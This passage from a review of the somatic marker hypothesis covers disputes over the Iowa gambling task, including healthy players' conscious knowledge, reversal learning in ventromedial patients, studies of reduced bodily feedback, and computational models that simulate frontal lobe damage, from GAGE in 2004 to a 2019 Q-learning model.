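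Risk might explain the patients' choices as well as the healthy players' sweating. Sanfey and Cohen mention this possibility in *Is knowing always feeling?* and cite a 2003 study by Sanfey and others. The study used four decks with the same average result but different spreads. Healthy people and some patients with ventromedial damage preferred the steadier decks, but other patients chose mostly from the most variable ones. A taste for risk may therefore affect some patients' play, but it cannot explain their failure with the reversed decks, because a player who liked risk would have chosen E and G and made money.

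### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that the open questions in the 1997 study had captured everything the players knew, since a player may forget to mention something or keep quiet about a guess. They randomly assigned 40 undergraduates to two groups of 20. One group answered the original questions and the other answered a detailed questionnaire, both at the same points in the game as in 1997.

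On the questionnaire, players rated each deck with a number and estimated its average result per card. They then gave the deck's usual win, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and the size of the average loss. They also named the deck they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game. The questions were ordered so that players rated the decks before they had to think about amounts, and estimated the overall result before they considered its parts.

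From the answers about wins and losses, Maia and McClelland worked out what each player ought to expect from a deck:

calculated net = usual win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

For deck B, the correct answers give an average result of 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25 dollars per card. A player who remembers the penalty as only 1,000 dollars gets 0, which is wrong but still below the +25 dollars for decks C and D. Inexact conscious knowledge could therefore be enough to play well.

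Maia and McClelland sorted players' knowledge into three levels, close to the pre-hunch, hunch and conceptual periods described in 1997. At level 0 a player expresses no preference for one of the best decks. At level 1 she prefers one of them but cannot report anything about its outcomes that would justify the preference. At level 2 she prefers one of them and can report enough about its outcomes to justify the preference.

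They also changed what counted as a good choice. The Iowa group had always counted decks A and B as bad, even in the opening cards, when they pay best. Maia and McClelland called a choice advantageous if it came from one of the two decks with the best average result in that player's own game so far. The player described earlier, who was 300 dollars ahead after 20 cards, had drawn two cards from deck A that paid 100 dollars each. Decks C and D had averaged a gain of 50 dollars, and deck B a loss of 39. Another card from A would count against her under the Iowa scoring, but nothing she had seen so far made A a worse choice than C or D.

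Each time Maia and McClelland asked, most players showed by every measure that they knew one of the best decks. However, two of the four decks counted as best, so a player naming decks at random would be right half the time. The evidence is stronger for players who were choosing well when asked. Almost all of them rated one of the best decks highest, and the great majority also gave numbers that justified the choice. Players showed knowledge of the best decks more often than they chose from them.

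Apart from some early cases that look like luck, only two players chose well while failing both numerical measures, the estimated net and the calculated one. One of them chose at random for most of the game. The other had described the decks in her own words with enough knowledge to have guided her choices. In each round of questions, a few other players passed one numerical measure and failed the other, as people might if they were estimating from patchy memories.

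The study therefore undermines the claim that people choose well before they know anything useful, but it does not show that the players used what they knew. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that players could draw on the same knowledge for both their spoken answers and their choices, without conscious thought in between. Detailed questions might also have led players to work out things they would otherwise have left vague. The two groups scored about equally well, so the questions did not noticeably improve play, but the group asked open questions may still have known less.

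Maia and McClelland proposed giving players a second task that occupies conscious thought. If unconscious knowledge guides choices, the distraction should do little harm. Dunn and colleagues report mixed results from such experiments. Turnbull and colleagues had 75 people play the original game alone, while repeating a word, or while making up random numbers. All three groups learned at a similar rate, though the group without a second task did slightly better. In a harder version with only one profitable deck, Hinson and colleagues found that holding a string of digits in mind made people play worse and interfered with their anticipatory responses. Perhaps people need conscious effort only when the decks are hard to tell apart, but no one had tested both kinds of distraction on both versions.

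### The Iowa group's answer

In their 2005 answer, Bechara and colleagues agreed that players develop hunches earlier than the 1997 study had suggested and that simply asking people what they know is a poor way to detect unconscious knowledge. As they now stated it, the hypothesis no longer depended on what players know. Dunn and colleagues rightly call this a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, but Damasio's original account allowed for markers that people notice, so the hypothesis survives the change.

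Bechara and colleagues did not accept that knowledge causes the sweating, and argued that the responses began when players had at most minimal knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) replied by testing when their own players knew that C and D were the good decks in the long run. By card 50, at least 80 percent knew this on every measure. The Iowa hunch period began at around card 50 on average, and in the 1997 recordings sweating did not differ significantly between the decks before then. Most players could therefore have known which decks were good by the time the difference in sweating became reliable.

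The Iowa group also argued that if healthy players know the good decks and still take cards from the others, as the critics had found, then knowledge is not enough and something like a marker must turn it into action. Maia and McClelland had a simpler explanation. A player who is still unsure about the four decks should occasionally try the ones that look worse, to find out whether she has misjudged them.

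The argument from the patients is harder to dismiss. Three of the ventromedial patients in the 1997 study could say which decks were bad, yet they did not sweat before choosing them. Bechara and colleagues asked why not, if knowledge makes people sweat. Maia and McClelland had suggested in 2004 that the damage might block the paths from knowledge to the body and to choice. Both sides then agree that the ventromedial cortex is needed to turn knowledge into a bodily response, but they disagree about whether that response, or the brain's imitation of it, influences the choice.

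A patient who had lost one ability and kept the other would help settle this. Maia and McClelland expected such cases because the ventromedial region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas. Accidents and tumours usually damage several of these at once. Researchers had already found in rats that one part of the amygdala controls bodily fear reactions and another controls the use of fear in choosing actions.

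In 2005 Naccache and colleagues described a patient, RMB, with damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. RMB had normal verbal and physical reactions to emotional pictures but did badly at the gambling task. Dunn and colleagues take this as a problem for the hypothesis. The case is suggestive, but the hypothesis concerns reactions like those to a deck that has lost money before, and a patient who reacts normally to pictures may not react normally to such a deck.

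### Giving up an early preference

Maia and McClelland also suggested that trouble with reversal learning could explain the patients' bad choices without involving markers. Reversal learning means changing a learned preference once the rewarded option starts to lose.

Edmund Rolls and colleagues had found in 1994 that patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes had difficulty with reversal. The patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen for points and to leave another alone, and then the researchers swapped the two. The patients could report that the rule had changed but did not change their behaviour to match, much like the gambling task patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. Bechara and colleagues objected that the damage in Rolls's patients extended further to the sides than in their own patients.

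In 2003 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested patients whose damage centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Each card from one deck won 50 dollars and each card from the other lost 50. Once a patient had picked the winning deck eight times in a row, the researchers swapped the decks, doing so up to five times within 50 cards. The ventromedial patients learned the first winning deck as well as healthy people did, but made about twice as many mistakes after the swaps. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had no significant trouble with either part. The patients who had the most trouble with reversals also coped worst with daily life.

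For the gambling task itself, Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, removed the need to reverse. As Kalidindi and colleagues describe the change, they moved the first eight cards of every deck to the bottom and exchanged two later cards in deck B. Decks A and B now looked bad from the beginning. With the penalties in the order given earlier, a player's first two cards from each deck would produce these totals in dollars:

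| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | +200 | +200 | +100 | +100 |
| Shuffled order | −400 | −1,050 | 0 | −150 |

The third card from the shuffled deck B costs another 1,250 dollars, so its total falls to −2,200.

Nine ventromedial patients played both versions. They did worse than healthy people with the original order. With the shuffled order, they averaged in the high 60s out of 100 for good cards and the healthy group in the low 70s, a difference that was not significant. People who had made more mistakes in the reversal task also tended to gain more from the shuffling (correlation 0.53). Fellows and Farah concluded that poor reversal learning explains most of the patients' failure.

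If the patients fail because they lack markers, they should also fail with the shuffled decks, which still have uncertain losses and the same long-run results. The experiment is therefore the most direct challenge to the Iowa group's interpretation of the patients' choices.

The shuffling changed the timing of the penalties as well as the need to reverse. In the original order, the first large penalty in deck B is the ninth card and the second comes five cards later. In the shuffled order, the second comes two cards after the first. This earlier reminder would also help a patient who quickly forgets losses, as the expectancy-valence model suggests these patients do.

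The patients' behaviour after the large penalty in the original game also fits poorly with an inability to reverse, because most of them did give up the deck, though only briefly. Eight of the nine stopped taking cards from deck B as soon as it cost them 1,250 dollars. They came back after four other choices on average, while healthy people stayed away for ten. Modellers later tried to reproduce this behaviour by simulating damage to the brain's reversal system.

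Damage to the dorsolateral cortex also impaired play, and poor reversal learning did not explain that impairment. In the Iowa group's 1998 study, however, patients with damage higher in the frontal lobes had played within the normal range. By 2005 the Iowa researchers accepted that dorsolateral damage ought to harm performance, for different reasons. More than one defect can therefore cause a bad score on the gambling task, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

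The two laboratories may also have studied different kinds of patients. Unlike the Iowa group, Fellows and Farah chose people by the location of the damage alone, which avoids selecting for the expected result but probably includes milder cases. Their patients' average net score in the original game was −1, compared with −9.2 for the Iowa patients. Their score rose slightly during the game, whereas the Iowa patients' score rose and then fell.

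The side of the damage may also matter. The damage seems to have been heavier on the left in Fellows and Farah's patients and on the right in the Iowa patients. In 2002 Tranel, Bechara and Denburg tested seven people with damage on one side only. The four with right-sided damage played badly and had serious problems at work and with other people, while the three with left-sided damage played almost normally and had jobs. Kalidindi and colleagues proposed giving the Iowa patients the reversal task and the shuffled decks, which would show whether the explanation holds for the people on whom Damasio based his hypothesis.

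Bechara and colleagues replied to the reversal account by arguing, among other things, that some of their patients can reverse a preference, since many do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule keeps changing. Maia and McClelland answered that the sorting test requires switching attention between features, such as from colour to shape, and that monkey experiments had tied this ability to a different part of the prefrontal cortex from the one needed to adapt when rewards are reversed.

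The Iowa group also argued that reversal needs an emotional "stop" signal, which would be a somatic marker. This would make the reversal results compatible with the hypothesis, but Maia and McClelland doubted that the signal has to involve the body. The ventromedial cortex sends fibres directly to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, and damage to the parts that receive these fibres also disrupts reversal. This pathway could support reversal without a racing heart or the brain's imitation of one. Bechara and colleagues did not say how an experiment could distinguish their stop signal from an ordinary signal that an option has become worse.

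### People whose brains receive less from the body

The sweating that accompanies good choices might be a side effect of making them. Researchers can test whether the body contributes to those choices by studying people whose illness or injury reduces the signals from the body to the brain. The Iowa group reported in a 1998 conference abstract that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, were mildly impaired at the card game. Dunn and colleagues give this result little weight because the group had never published the full study.

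In 2001, North and O'Carroll tested people whose spinal cords were damaged at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which blocks most sensation from the body below the injury. These patients played as well as healthy volunteers. In 2004, Heims and colleagues tested six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. These patients could not produce the bodily reactions that the Iowa group had recorded, yet they chose significantly more good cards than the comparison group did. Small samples often hide a real impairment, but that cannot explain why the patients did better.

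Martin and colleagues got a more ambiguous result from epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain. The patients played twice, once with hidden stimulation and once without. With stimulation they shifted from the bad decks to the good ones as the game went on, and without it they shifted the other way. Their overall scores did not differ, so the experiment only hints that signals from the body affect decisions.

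Defenders of the hypothesis have two explanations for the good performance of the injured and ill players. The first is that some bodily signals still reached the brain. After a spinal injury, the vagus nerve, facial muscles and hormones in the blood can still influence the brain, and people with autonomic failure can still feel their muscles. The second is the as-if body loop, which North and O'Carroll's volunteers might have come to rely on more because they had lived with their injuries for a long time.

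The spinal injury result fits Damasio's expectation in 1996 that interfering with the body would make little difference to how most adults play. But Dunn and colleagues observe that no one can block both the as-if loop and every route from the body, so experiments of this kind can hardly count against the hypothesis.

Brain scans cast some doubt on the as-if loop as a defence. Critchley and colleagues scanned 15 people with pure autonomic failure in 2003 and found reduced grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, areas that register and regulate the state of the body. If the as-if loop depends on these areas, the disease should weaken both loops, and people with it should not have beaten healthy players. But the shrinkage was only partial, so the areas may still have worked well enough.

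Bechara also proposed in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. The Iowa gambling task is the standard example of a decision with uncertain outcomes, so if he is right, people with little bodily feedback should play it badly. The available results suggest that either the proposal is wrong or the remaining signals from the body are enough. The proposal still makes the hypothesis easier to test than a version in which either loop can replace the other at any time.

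### The 2006 review

Dunn and colleagues, psychologists at the Medical Research Council's brain sciences unit in Cambridge, reviewed these disputes and concluded that the gambling task could no longer serve as the main evidence for the hypothesis. Players understand the decks better than the Iowa group had assumed, the meaning of the skin responses is unclear, and reversal learning, working memory or a taste for risk might explain bad play. They wrote that Damasio's idea "requires additional empirical support to remain tenable", though they did not think anyone had refuted it.

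They also found the hypothesis vague on a crucial point, because Damasio had not explained how the many signals from the organs, muscles and hormones combine into one marker that the brain can use to tell whether an option is good or bad. Rolls had raised a related objection in 1996. For the body to react to a bad deck, the brain must already have judged that the deck is bad, so it could use that judgement directly. Damasio and his colleagues had answered in advance that the bodily system is ancient and has worked well. Evolution often keeps roundabout arrangements, so the brain could work this way, but this gives no positive reason to think it does.

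The review found more support for the hypothesis's anatomical claims. Damage to the ventromedial cortex, the amygdala or the right somatosensory and insular areas harms performance on the task, much as Damasio had proposed, and brain scans of healthy players often show activity in the same network. Dunn and colleagues would add the dorsolateral cortex to this network and give more weight to the right side of the brain. Scans had not consistently shown activity in the orbitofrontal region, possibly because the scanners of the time picked up poor signals there.

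This support does little to settle the dispute, because the critics also gave the ventromedial cortex a central role. The same regions could learn the value of each deck and pass it directly to the systems that control action. In 2005 Oya and colleagues at Iowa fitted a learning model of this general kind to the gambling task, without referring to somatic markers, as Dunn and colleagues note.

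## Simulated brain damage in network and cognitive models, 2004 to 2019

Lesion studies had shown that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to play the Iowa gambling task well, but not what the region contributes. From 2004, several groups built models whose parts stand for brain regions or mental processes. A modeller makes the model play like a healthy person, then removes or weakens one part and checks whether the model plays like a patient. If it does, the function the modeller gave that part could explain the patients' choices. The brain may still work differently, because another model may match their choices equally well.

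### GAGE

Wagar and Thagard named their 2004 model GAGE, after Phineas Gage. It consists of spiking units, which are simulated nerve cells that signal to one another in brief pulses. Groups of units represent the ventromedial cortex, the amygdala, the hippocampus and the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. The hippocampus, in the temporal lobe, registers the situation a person is in.

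A blog post on models of thought and emotion, *Week 6* (2008), describes how GAGE makes a choice. When GAGE evaluates deck B, for example, the ventromedial units retrieve a memory of what that choice has led to and, through the amygdala, bring back the bodily state that went with it. The amygdala also responds to the 100 dollars the card will pay at once. Both signals reach the nucleus accumbens, which acts as a gate. The hippocampus lets only the signals that fit the present situation pass through to the areas that make the decision.

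Wagar and Thagard trained GAGE on the gambling task. The intact model took more cards from the good decks. Without its ventromedial units, it followed the immediate reward, as the patients in the 1994 study had seemed to do. In a second simulation, context from the hippocampus determined which of two emotional reactions GAGE had to the same thing.

GAGE is close to Damasio's account because a stored link brings back an emotional state before the choice. Its amygdala units stand in for the body, so the model has at most an as-if body loop. It also leaves out the somatosensory cortices, which Damasio considered essential to both the body loop and the as-if loop.

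In *Anatomy of a Decision* (2006), Frank and Claus objected that GAGE does not learn what its ventromedial units represent. The modellers supply those patterns directly, so they called the effect of removing the units "somewhat of a foregone conclusion". The criticism is fair, because if one part of a model holds the long-term result of each deck and another holds the immediate reward, removing the first part must leave a model that favours immediate rewards.

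The competition between the two signals also fits poorly with results from Iowa patients who had lost the amygdala. If the amygdala only drew people towards immediate rewards, losing it should have improved their play, but they played badly. GAGE can avoid this problem if the ventromedial units need the amygdala to express their own signal. Simulated damage to either region would then have to lead to bad choices.

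### How often a choice pays and how much

Frank and Claus wanted a model that learns the value of each deck from its results. They divided the work between two systems. The first is the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. In the model, each possible action has "go" units that promote it and "no-go" units that hold it back. An outcome better than expected triggers a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the go units for the action just taken. A worse outcome causes a dip, which strengthens the no-go units. After many repetitions, the action becomes a habit.

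The second system is the orbitofrontal cortex, which keeps recent gains and losses in working memory. Units in its middle part hold gains and push the basal ganglia towards a "go" response, while units further out hold losses and push towards "no-go". Memories of large outcomes fade more slowly than memories of small ones. The amygdala signals the size of each outcome, a value the modellers set directly. Frank and Claus point out that the memories of gains and losses need not be conscious.

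Their gambling simulation is simpler than the Iowa version. The network sees one of two decks at a time and either plays the card or passes. Frank and Claus used two sets of payoffs:

| Payoffs | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | Gains 1 on 70% of cards, loses 1 on 30% | Gains 1 on 30%, loses 1 on 70% |
| Average result per card | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rare outcomes larger | Gains 1 on 70%, loses 3.5 on 30% | Gains 3.5 on 30%, loses 1 on 70% |
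| Average result per card | −0.35 | +0.35 |

When all payoffs are the same size, a player can succeed by noticing which deck wins more often. When the rare outcomes are larger, the deck that usually wins loses in the long run, like deck B in the Iowa version. After 140 trials, the intact network played the better deck more often under both sets of payoffs. Without the orbitofrontal layers, the network succeeded only when the payoffs were equal in size, and with larger rare outcomes it increasingly favoured deck A as training went on.

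To test whether the basal ganglia failed only because every gain produced the same simulated dopamine burst, Frank and Claus ran a version in which large outcomes changed the dopamine level by 0.5 and small ones by 0.2. The damaged network still chose badly. But in this version the average dopamine signal for deck A is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01, so even a learner that averaged perfectly would value the decks almost equally. They defend the narrow range with recordings from monkeys, in which dopamine cells responded less than proportionally to larger rewards. Whether the basal ganglia can learn about outcome size depends heavily on that range.

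The same parameters also reproduced the reversal problem. The network had to choose one stimulus and avoid another, and after 200 trials the researchers swapped them. Both intact networks and those without the orbitofrontal layers learned the first rule, but after another 200 trials the damaged networks made more errors on the new one, much like Fellows and Farah's patients. By the time of the swap, the network has a strong habit of choosing the first stimulus, and without the orbitofrontal layers only repeated dips in dopamine can weaken it. An intact network also stores the latest loss and can use it to suppress the habit on the next trial. Poor gambling performance and poor reversal learning could therefore both come from the loss of the same kind of memory.

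Gustavo Deco and Edmund Rolls had published another reversal model in 2005. As Frank and Claus describe it, an error inhibits the active orbitofrontal cells, which switches them to the other stimulus. This mechanism works when there are two stimuli and one of them is always rewarded, but the model doesn't explain how the cells learn the values or how they would handle four decks.

In a third test, the networks learned to respond to a stimulus for a reward, and the researchers then made the reward unpleasant. Only 44 percent of intact networks still responded, but networks without the orbitofrontal layers kept responding out of habit. Networks with a damaged striatum adjusted best, with only 28 percent still responding. Rats and monkeys with similar damage behave similarly, so the model also accounts for behavior outside the gambling task that inspired it.

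The simulated lesion predicts a specific pattern of choices on the original Iowa decks. About nine in ten cards from decks B and D leave the player with a gain, compared with five in ten from deck A, so a player who knows only how often a deck pays should favour B and D and avoid A. The net score would hide this pattern because it combines A with B and C with D. Frank and Claus acknowledge that the Iowa version was not designed to test their account.

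They also predicted that people with orbitofrontal damage would eventually beat healthy people when only the frequency of winning matters. In the simulation where wins and losses were the same size, the intact network kept reacting to the occasional unusual outcome, while the damaged one settled on the better deck.

Frank and Claus also predicted that people with Parkinson's disease, which reduces dopamine in the basal ganglia, would do badly in gambling tasks with several decks. This fits poorly with a 2001 study by Stout and colleagues, in which Parkinson's patients performed normally on the Iowa version.

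Frank and Claus left the insula and the somatosensory cortex out of their model because they were not modelling the conscious experience of emotion. They suggested that later models should represent the bodily states that accompany emotion. In their model the amygdala transmits only the size of an outcome, so the model reproduces several effects of orbitofrontal damage without a somatic marker.

### Memories that come to mind

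In their 2004 conference paper *Memory, Emotion, and Rationality*, Fum and Stocco treated the gambling task as a test of memory. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind in which recall follows fixed equations. Their simulated player recalls one past result for each deck it considers, treats that result as typical of the deck, and usually picks the deck with the best recalled result.

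Which result comes to mind depends on its activation. In the version the group published in 2005, the main terms are:

activation = ln(number of uses ÷ √age) + W × association with the deck + η × emotional impact

emotional impact = ln(size of the outcome) ÷ ln(size of the largest outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, age is the time since the player first stored the memory, W is the amount of attention available, and η is the strength of the orbitofrontal contribution. Results are easier to recall when they are common, recent or large.

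Suppose a player draws nine cards from deck B. Each pays 100 dollars, and the ninth also costs 1,250. If age is counted in cards, the first term is ln(9 ÷ √9) = 1.10 for the win and ln(1 ÷ √1) = 0 for the loss. After four more winning cards, it is 1.28 for the win and −0.80 for the loss. Without the emotional term, the player will therefore tend to remember deck B as the deck that pays 100 dollars. With η at 2, the emotional term adds 2.0 to the loss and 1.3 to the win, which closes about a third of the gap. The 2005 version also reduces the emotional impact of wins, which narrows the gap further.

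Fum and Stocco found that the standard ACT-R equations, which have no emotional term, produced play like that of the orbitofrontal patients. They had to add an emotional term, with η set to 2, to reproduce healthy play. On this account, the patients react normally to a loss but cannot use the strength of that reaction to recall the loss later.

Fum and Stocco's model also led to a prediction outside the gambling task. Disappointment is a direct reaction to a bad result, but regret requires imagining what another choice would have brought, so orbitofrontal patients should feel disappointment but have trouble with regret. Camille and colleagues reported in 2004 that such patients did not experience regret normally. Fum and Stocco had not built their model to explain regret, so this finding supports it better than another match to the card scores would.

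Fum and Stocco rejected a simpler model in which players keep an average for each deck, arguing that it could never explain why patients stay with decks that have become losing ones. Their claim was too strong, because a running average that gives most of its weight to the latest card can explain this.

Stocco, Fum and Zalla (2005) used the model in *Revising the Role of Somatic Markers in the Gambling Task* to propose a change to Damasio's hypothesis. They kept the idea that emotions are reactions the brain senses in the body, but dropped the claim that markers guide people unconsciously. They proposed that markers help people consciously recall the emotional results of earlier choices. People can then decide against the feeling, as the healthy volunteers of Tomb and colleagues may have done when they chose decks that had large penalties but paid well overall.

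The group simulated three kinds of damage by changing a different part of the equations for each:

| Damage | Change to the model | Simulated play |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | η set to 0 | Clear preference for the bad decks |
| Amygdala | Emotional impact of losses set to 0 | Slight preference for the bad decks |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | W reduced from 2 to 1 | Preference for the good decks |

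Stocco and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each of the last two kinds of damage. The results resembled the Iowa group's findings, including the 1998 finding that patients with dorsolateral damage had poor working memory but played within the normal range. The researchers did not adjust any parameter to improve the match.

However, the difference between the first two rows comes largely from what the modellers chose to remove. For the amygdala, they removed only the impact of losses. Yet the Iowa patients with amygdala damage had no skin response to wins either, and Stocco and colleagues themselves cite a brain scanning study in which the amygdala responded to both wins and losses. If the emotional impact of every outcome is 0, the last term disappears and the simulated amygdala patient becomes identical to the orbitofrontal one.

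The dorsolateral result depends on the form of the equation. In the 2004 paper, W also multiplies the emotional term, so lowering W would have weakened the emotional contribution too. There is also a conflicting finding to explain: Fellows and Farah found that, contrary to the Iowa result, dorsolateral damage impaired play.

The three ventromedial patients who could say which decks were bad are harder to explain with this model. Its simulated players can report the same memories that guide their choices, so a simulated patient who recalls deck B as a winning deck should describe it that way.

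Neither version simulates the body. The emotional impact is a number calculated from the amount of money, and the 2005 paper interprets it as the memory of a bodily state.

### Learning too fast

Kalidindi and colleagues built a much simpler model to compare explanations of the patients' choices. Their simulated player explores on a fixed share of turns by picking a deck at random, and otherwise picks the deck with the highest estimated value.

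In the first version of the model, each deck's value was the plain average of all the cards drawn from it. This version matched healthy players when 58 percent of turns were exploratory, but it could not match the patients, because a player who averages every card eventually finds the good decks. Even with exploration on 99 percent of turns, the model did no worse than random play, whereas the patients scored below zero overall.

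They then switched to the prediction-error rule and kept exploration at 55 percent for everyone. A learning rate of 0.2 reproduced healthy play, and 0.95 reproduced the patients' play. At 0.95, the value of a deck nearly equals the result of its latest card. A bad deck whose last card had no penalty is therefore valued at nearly 100 dollars, while a good deck can never be valued at more than 50.

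Kalidindi and colleagues measured the simulation's error by summing the squared differences between simulated and real scores over five blocks of 20 choices, then compared this total with the squared difference between patients and healthy people. For the patients, the error was 3 to 6 percent of that difference in three versions of the task, but 45 percent for the original reversed cards, where the real patients had chosen almost at random.

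Kalidindi and colleagues used the patients' pooled scores to assess four explanations. One, suggested by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, is that such patients have lost their preferences. This fits the results with the original reversed cards, but with the original decks the patients' scores differed from random play in the first, fourth and fifth blocks. Another explanation, a taste for risk, again fails to fit the results with the reversed decks. In the computer version, the patients averaged −14 and healthy people averaged 35.

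The patients did better in the reversed games, where a few cards are enough to show which decks are good, and this gives some support to poor reversal learning as an explanation. Kalidindi and colleagues thought the Iowa group's own explanation, insensitivity to the future, fitted best. They proposed a different cause, however, which is that the patients seem to ignore the future because old results have almost no influence on their estimates.

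The fast learning rate agrees with the one Yechiam and colleagues found by fitting a choice model to individual patients. But as Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to reconcile with the patients' errors on reversal tasks, because a player who learns from the latest result should adapt quickly when the rule changes. On Fellows and Farah's reversal task, the simulated patient made about as many errors as the real patients, but often at different points. With Fellows and Farah's shuffled decks, it started well and then drifted to the bad decks, while the real patients did about as well as healthy people.

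The model contains no emotion or bodily state, yet one number in it accounts for most of the difference between healthy people and the Iowa patients. A good fit to the card scores therefore cannot by itself be evidence for a somatic marker.

### Learning that stops too soon

Koluman, Child and Weyde (2019), in *Modelling Emotion Based Reward Valuation with Computational Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the patients' scores with nearly the opposite mechanism. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program updates the value of each action from its results. The learning rate starts at 0.9 and shrinks as the game goes on. Reducing it by 15 percent at each step gave scores in the healthy range, and reducing it by 43 percent gave scores in the patients' range. After ten steps the simulated healthy player's learning rate is still 0.18, but the simulated patient's is only 0.003, so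 the patient has almost stopped learning.

Koluman and colleagues conclude that the patients remain "mired in the past" because early wins from decks A and B convince them that these decks are good, and later penalties do not change that belief. In the shuffled version the penalties come early, so a player who then stops learning already judges the decks correctly. The model therefore passes the shuffled version with either setting, as Fellows and Farah's patients did. Kalidindi's model could not do this.

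The criteria for a match were loose. Koluman and colleagues compared only the share of good cards in a whole game of 100 choices, which they measured from published graphs. For patients playing the original version, they accepted any value between 37 and 50 percent. For the shuffled version, they had one study of nine patients and accepted anything from 51 to 83 percent. They also had to make the simulated players explore on 40 percent of turns, because simulated players that explored less did much better than people.

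The two models predict very different effects from a player's first large penalty. The table shows the estimated value of deck B, starting from 0 and counting only draws from that deck.

| Model and setting | After eight wins | After the ninth card, with its 1,250-dollar penalty | After one more win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalidindi, healthy (rate 0.2) | 83 | −163 | −111 |
| Kalidindi, patient (rate 0.95) | 100 | −1,088 | 41 |
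| Koluman, healthy (rate falls 15% a step) | 100 | −207 | −143 |
| Koluman, patient (rate falls 43% a step) | 98 | 85 | 85 |

After the penalty, Koluman's simulated patient still values deck B at 85 dollars, more than a good deck can ever be worth, so it will keep choosing deck B. Nearly all of Fellows and Farah's real patients stopped choosing that deck immediately.

Kalidindi's simulated patient leaves deck B, as real patients did. It can return only by exploring, which takes it to deck B on about 14 percent of turns, so on average it makes about six other choices first. The simulated healthy player explores just as often and returns just as soon, but real patients returned well before healthy people did. The model can explain why patients stay once they have returned, since two wins are enough to make the deck look best again, but not why they return sooner.

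Koluman and colleagues describe the learned value as a combined emotional signal and suggest that emotion might start and end a short period of learning. The program does not depend on this interpretation. The value is an estimate of money, and the program has no separate emotional or bodily state.

### Two models with more emotion and no patients to match

Thagard also worked on a second network, ANDREA, whose purpose was to explain how emotion affects the way people value gains and losses. Litt, Eliasmith and Thagard, in *Neural Affective Decision Theory*, describe a simulation of several thousand neurons in seven brain areas. The orbitofrontal cortex holds a first estimate of an outcome's value, and the amygdala holds the level of emotional arousal. The model multiplies them:

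felt value = arousal × estimated value

In the model, surprises raise arousal. Dopamine cells signal that an outcome is better than expected, and serotonin cells signal that it is worse, with the serotonin signal having the stronger effect. Losses also activate two frontal areas that help change a plan, which raises arousal further. Losses therefore count for more than gains of the same size, about twice as much for moderate amounts, which is close to what experiments with people have found. The felt value levels off for very large gains and losses because neurons have a maximum firing rate.

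ANDREA gives emotion a larger role than most models of the gambling task do, but it represents emotion as arousal within the brain and has no insula or somatosensory cortex to sense the body. Its treatment of the amygdala also fits poorly with a lesion study described earlier, in which patients with amygdala damage made poor decisions about gains and normal ones about losses. In ANDREA, arousal multiplies both gains and losses and rises more for losses, so weakening the amygdala should affect decisions about losses at least as much as decisions about gains.

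In *A computational cognitive-affective model of decision-making* (2017), Dancy and Schwartz used a version of ACT-R that adds simulated physiology and basic emotional systems, so that thirst, for example, can make the model seek rewards more strongly. They used it to model 93 students who played the Iowa gambling task. Pictures flashed on the screen for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, only after a choice from a bad deck. The pictures were unpleasant, neutral or pleasant, depending on the group.

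The model converts published ratings of each picture into a level of fear and a level of reward seeking. These levels alter the reward that strengthens the rules the model has just used. The model also stores memories of what each deck paid and picks decks based on them. Its average scores over the five blocks followed roughly the same course as the students', with squared correlations of 0.94 for the neutral group, 0.81 for the pleasant group and 0.56 for the unpleasant group.

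These figures provide little evidence about emotion, because each compares only five points and the model fitted best when the pictures were neutral. The three groups of students did not differ significantly in their scores, so there was almost no difference for the emotional part of the model to explain. The architecture includes a body, but the pictures set the emotional levels in this task, whereas a somatic marker would have to come from the player's own wins and losses with each deck. Dancy and Schwartz did not simulate any brain damage.

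### One pattern of choices and several mechanisms

The table compares the models by the part the modellers changed to imitate damage and by what stands for the body.

| Model | What guides the choice | Simulated damage | Results it reproduces | Bodily signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAGE (2004) | Expected and immediate outcomes that pass a gate | Ventromedial units removed | Patients' preference for bad decks | Amygdala units stand for a bodily state |
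| Fum and Stocco (2004) | The result most easily recalled for each deck | Emotional term removed | Patients' choices among the decks | None |
| Stocco and colleagues (2005) | The same | Separate changes for three regions | Iowa patients with each kind of damage | A number for emotional impact, interpreted as a remembered bodily state |
| Kalidindi and colleagues (2005) | A running value for each deck | Learning rate raised to 0.95 | Patients' scores by block | None |
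| Frank and Claus (2006) | Habits, plus memory of recent gains and losses | Orbitofrontal layers removed | Bad choices in a two-deck game, poor reversal, habits that outlast a reward | None |
| ANDREA | Estimated value multiplied by arousal | None for the gambling task | Stronger reactions to losses than to gains | Arousal, without a sensed body |
| Dancy and Schwartz (2017) | Memories of each deck and rules strengthened by reward | None | Healthy students' scores by block | Simulated physiology, but pictures set the emotional levels |
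| Koluman and colleagues (2019) | A running value for each deck | Learning rate falls faster | Patients' share of good cards, original and shuffled decks | None |

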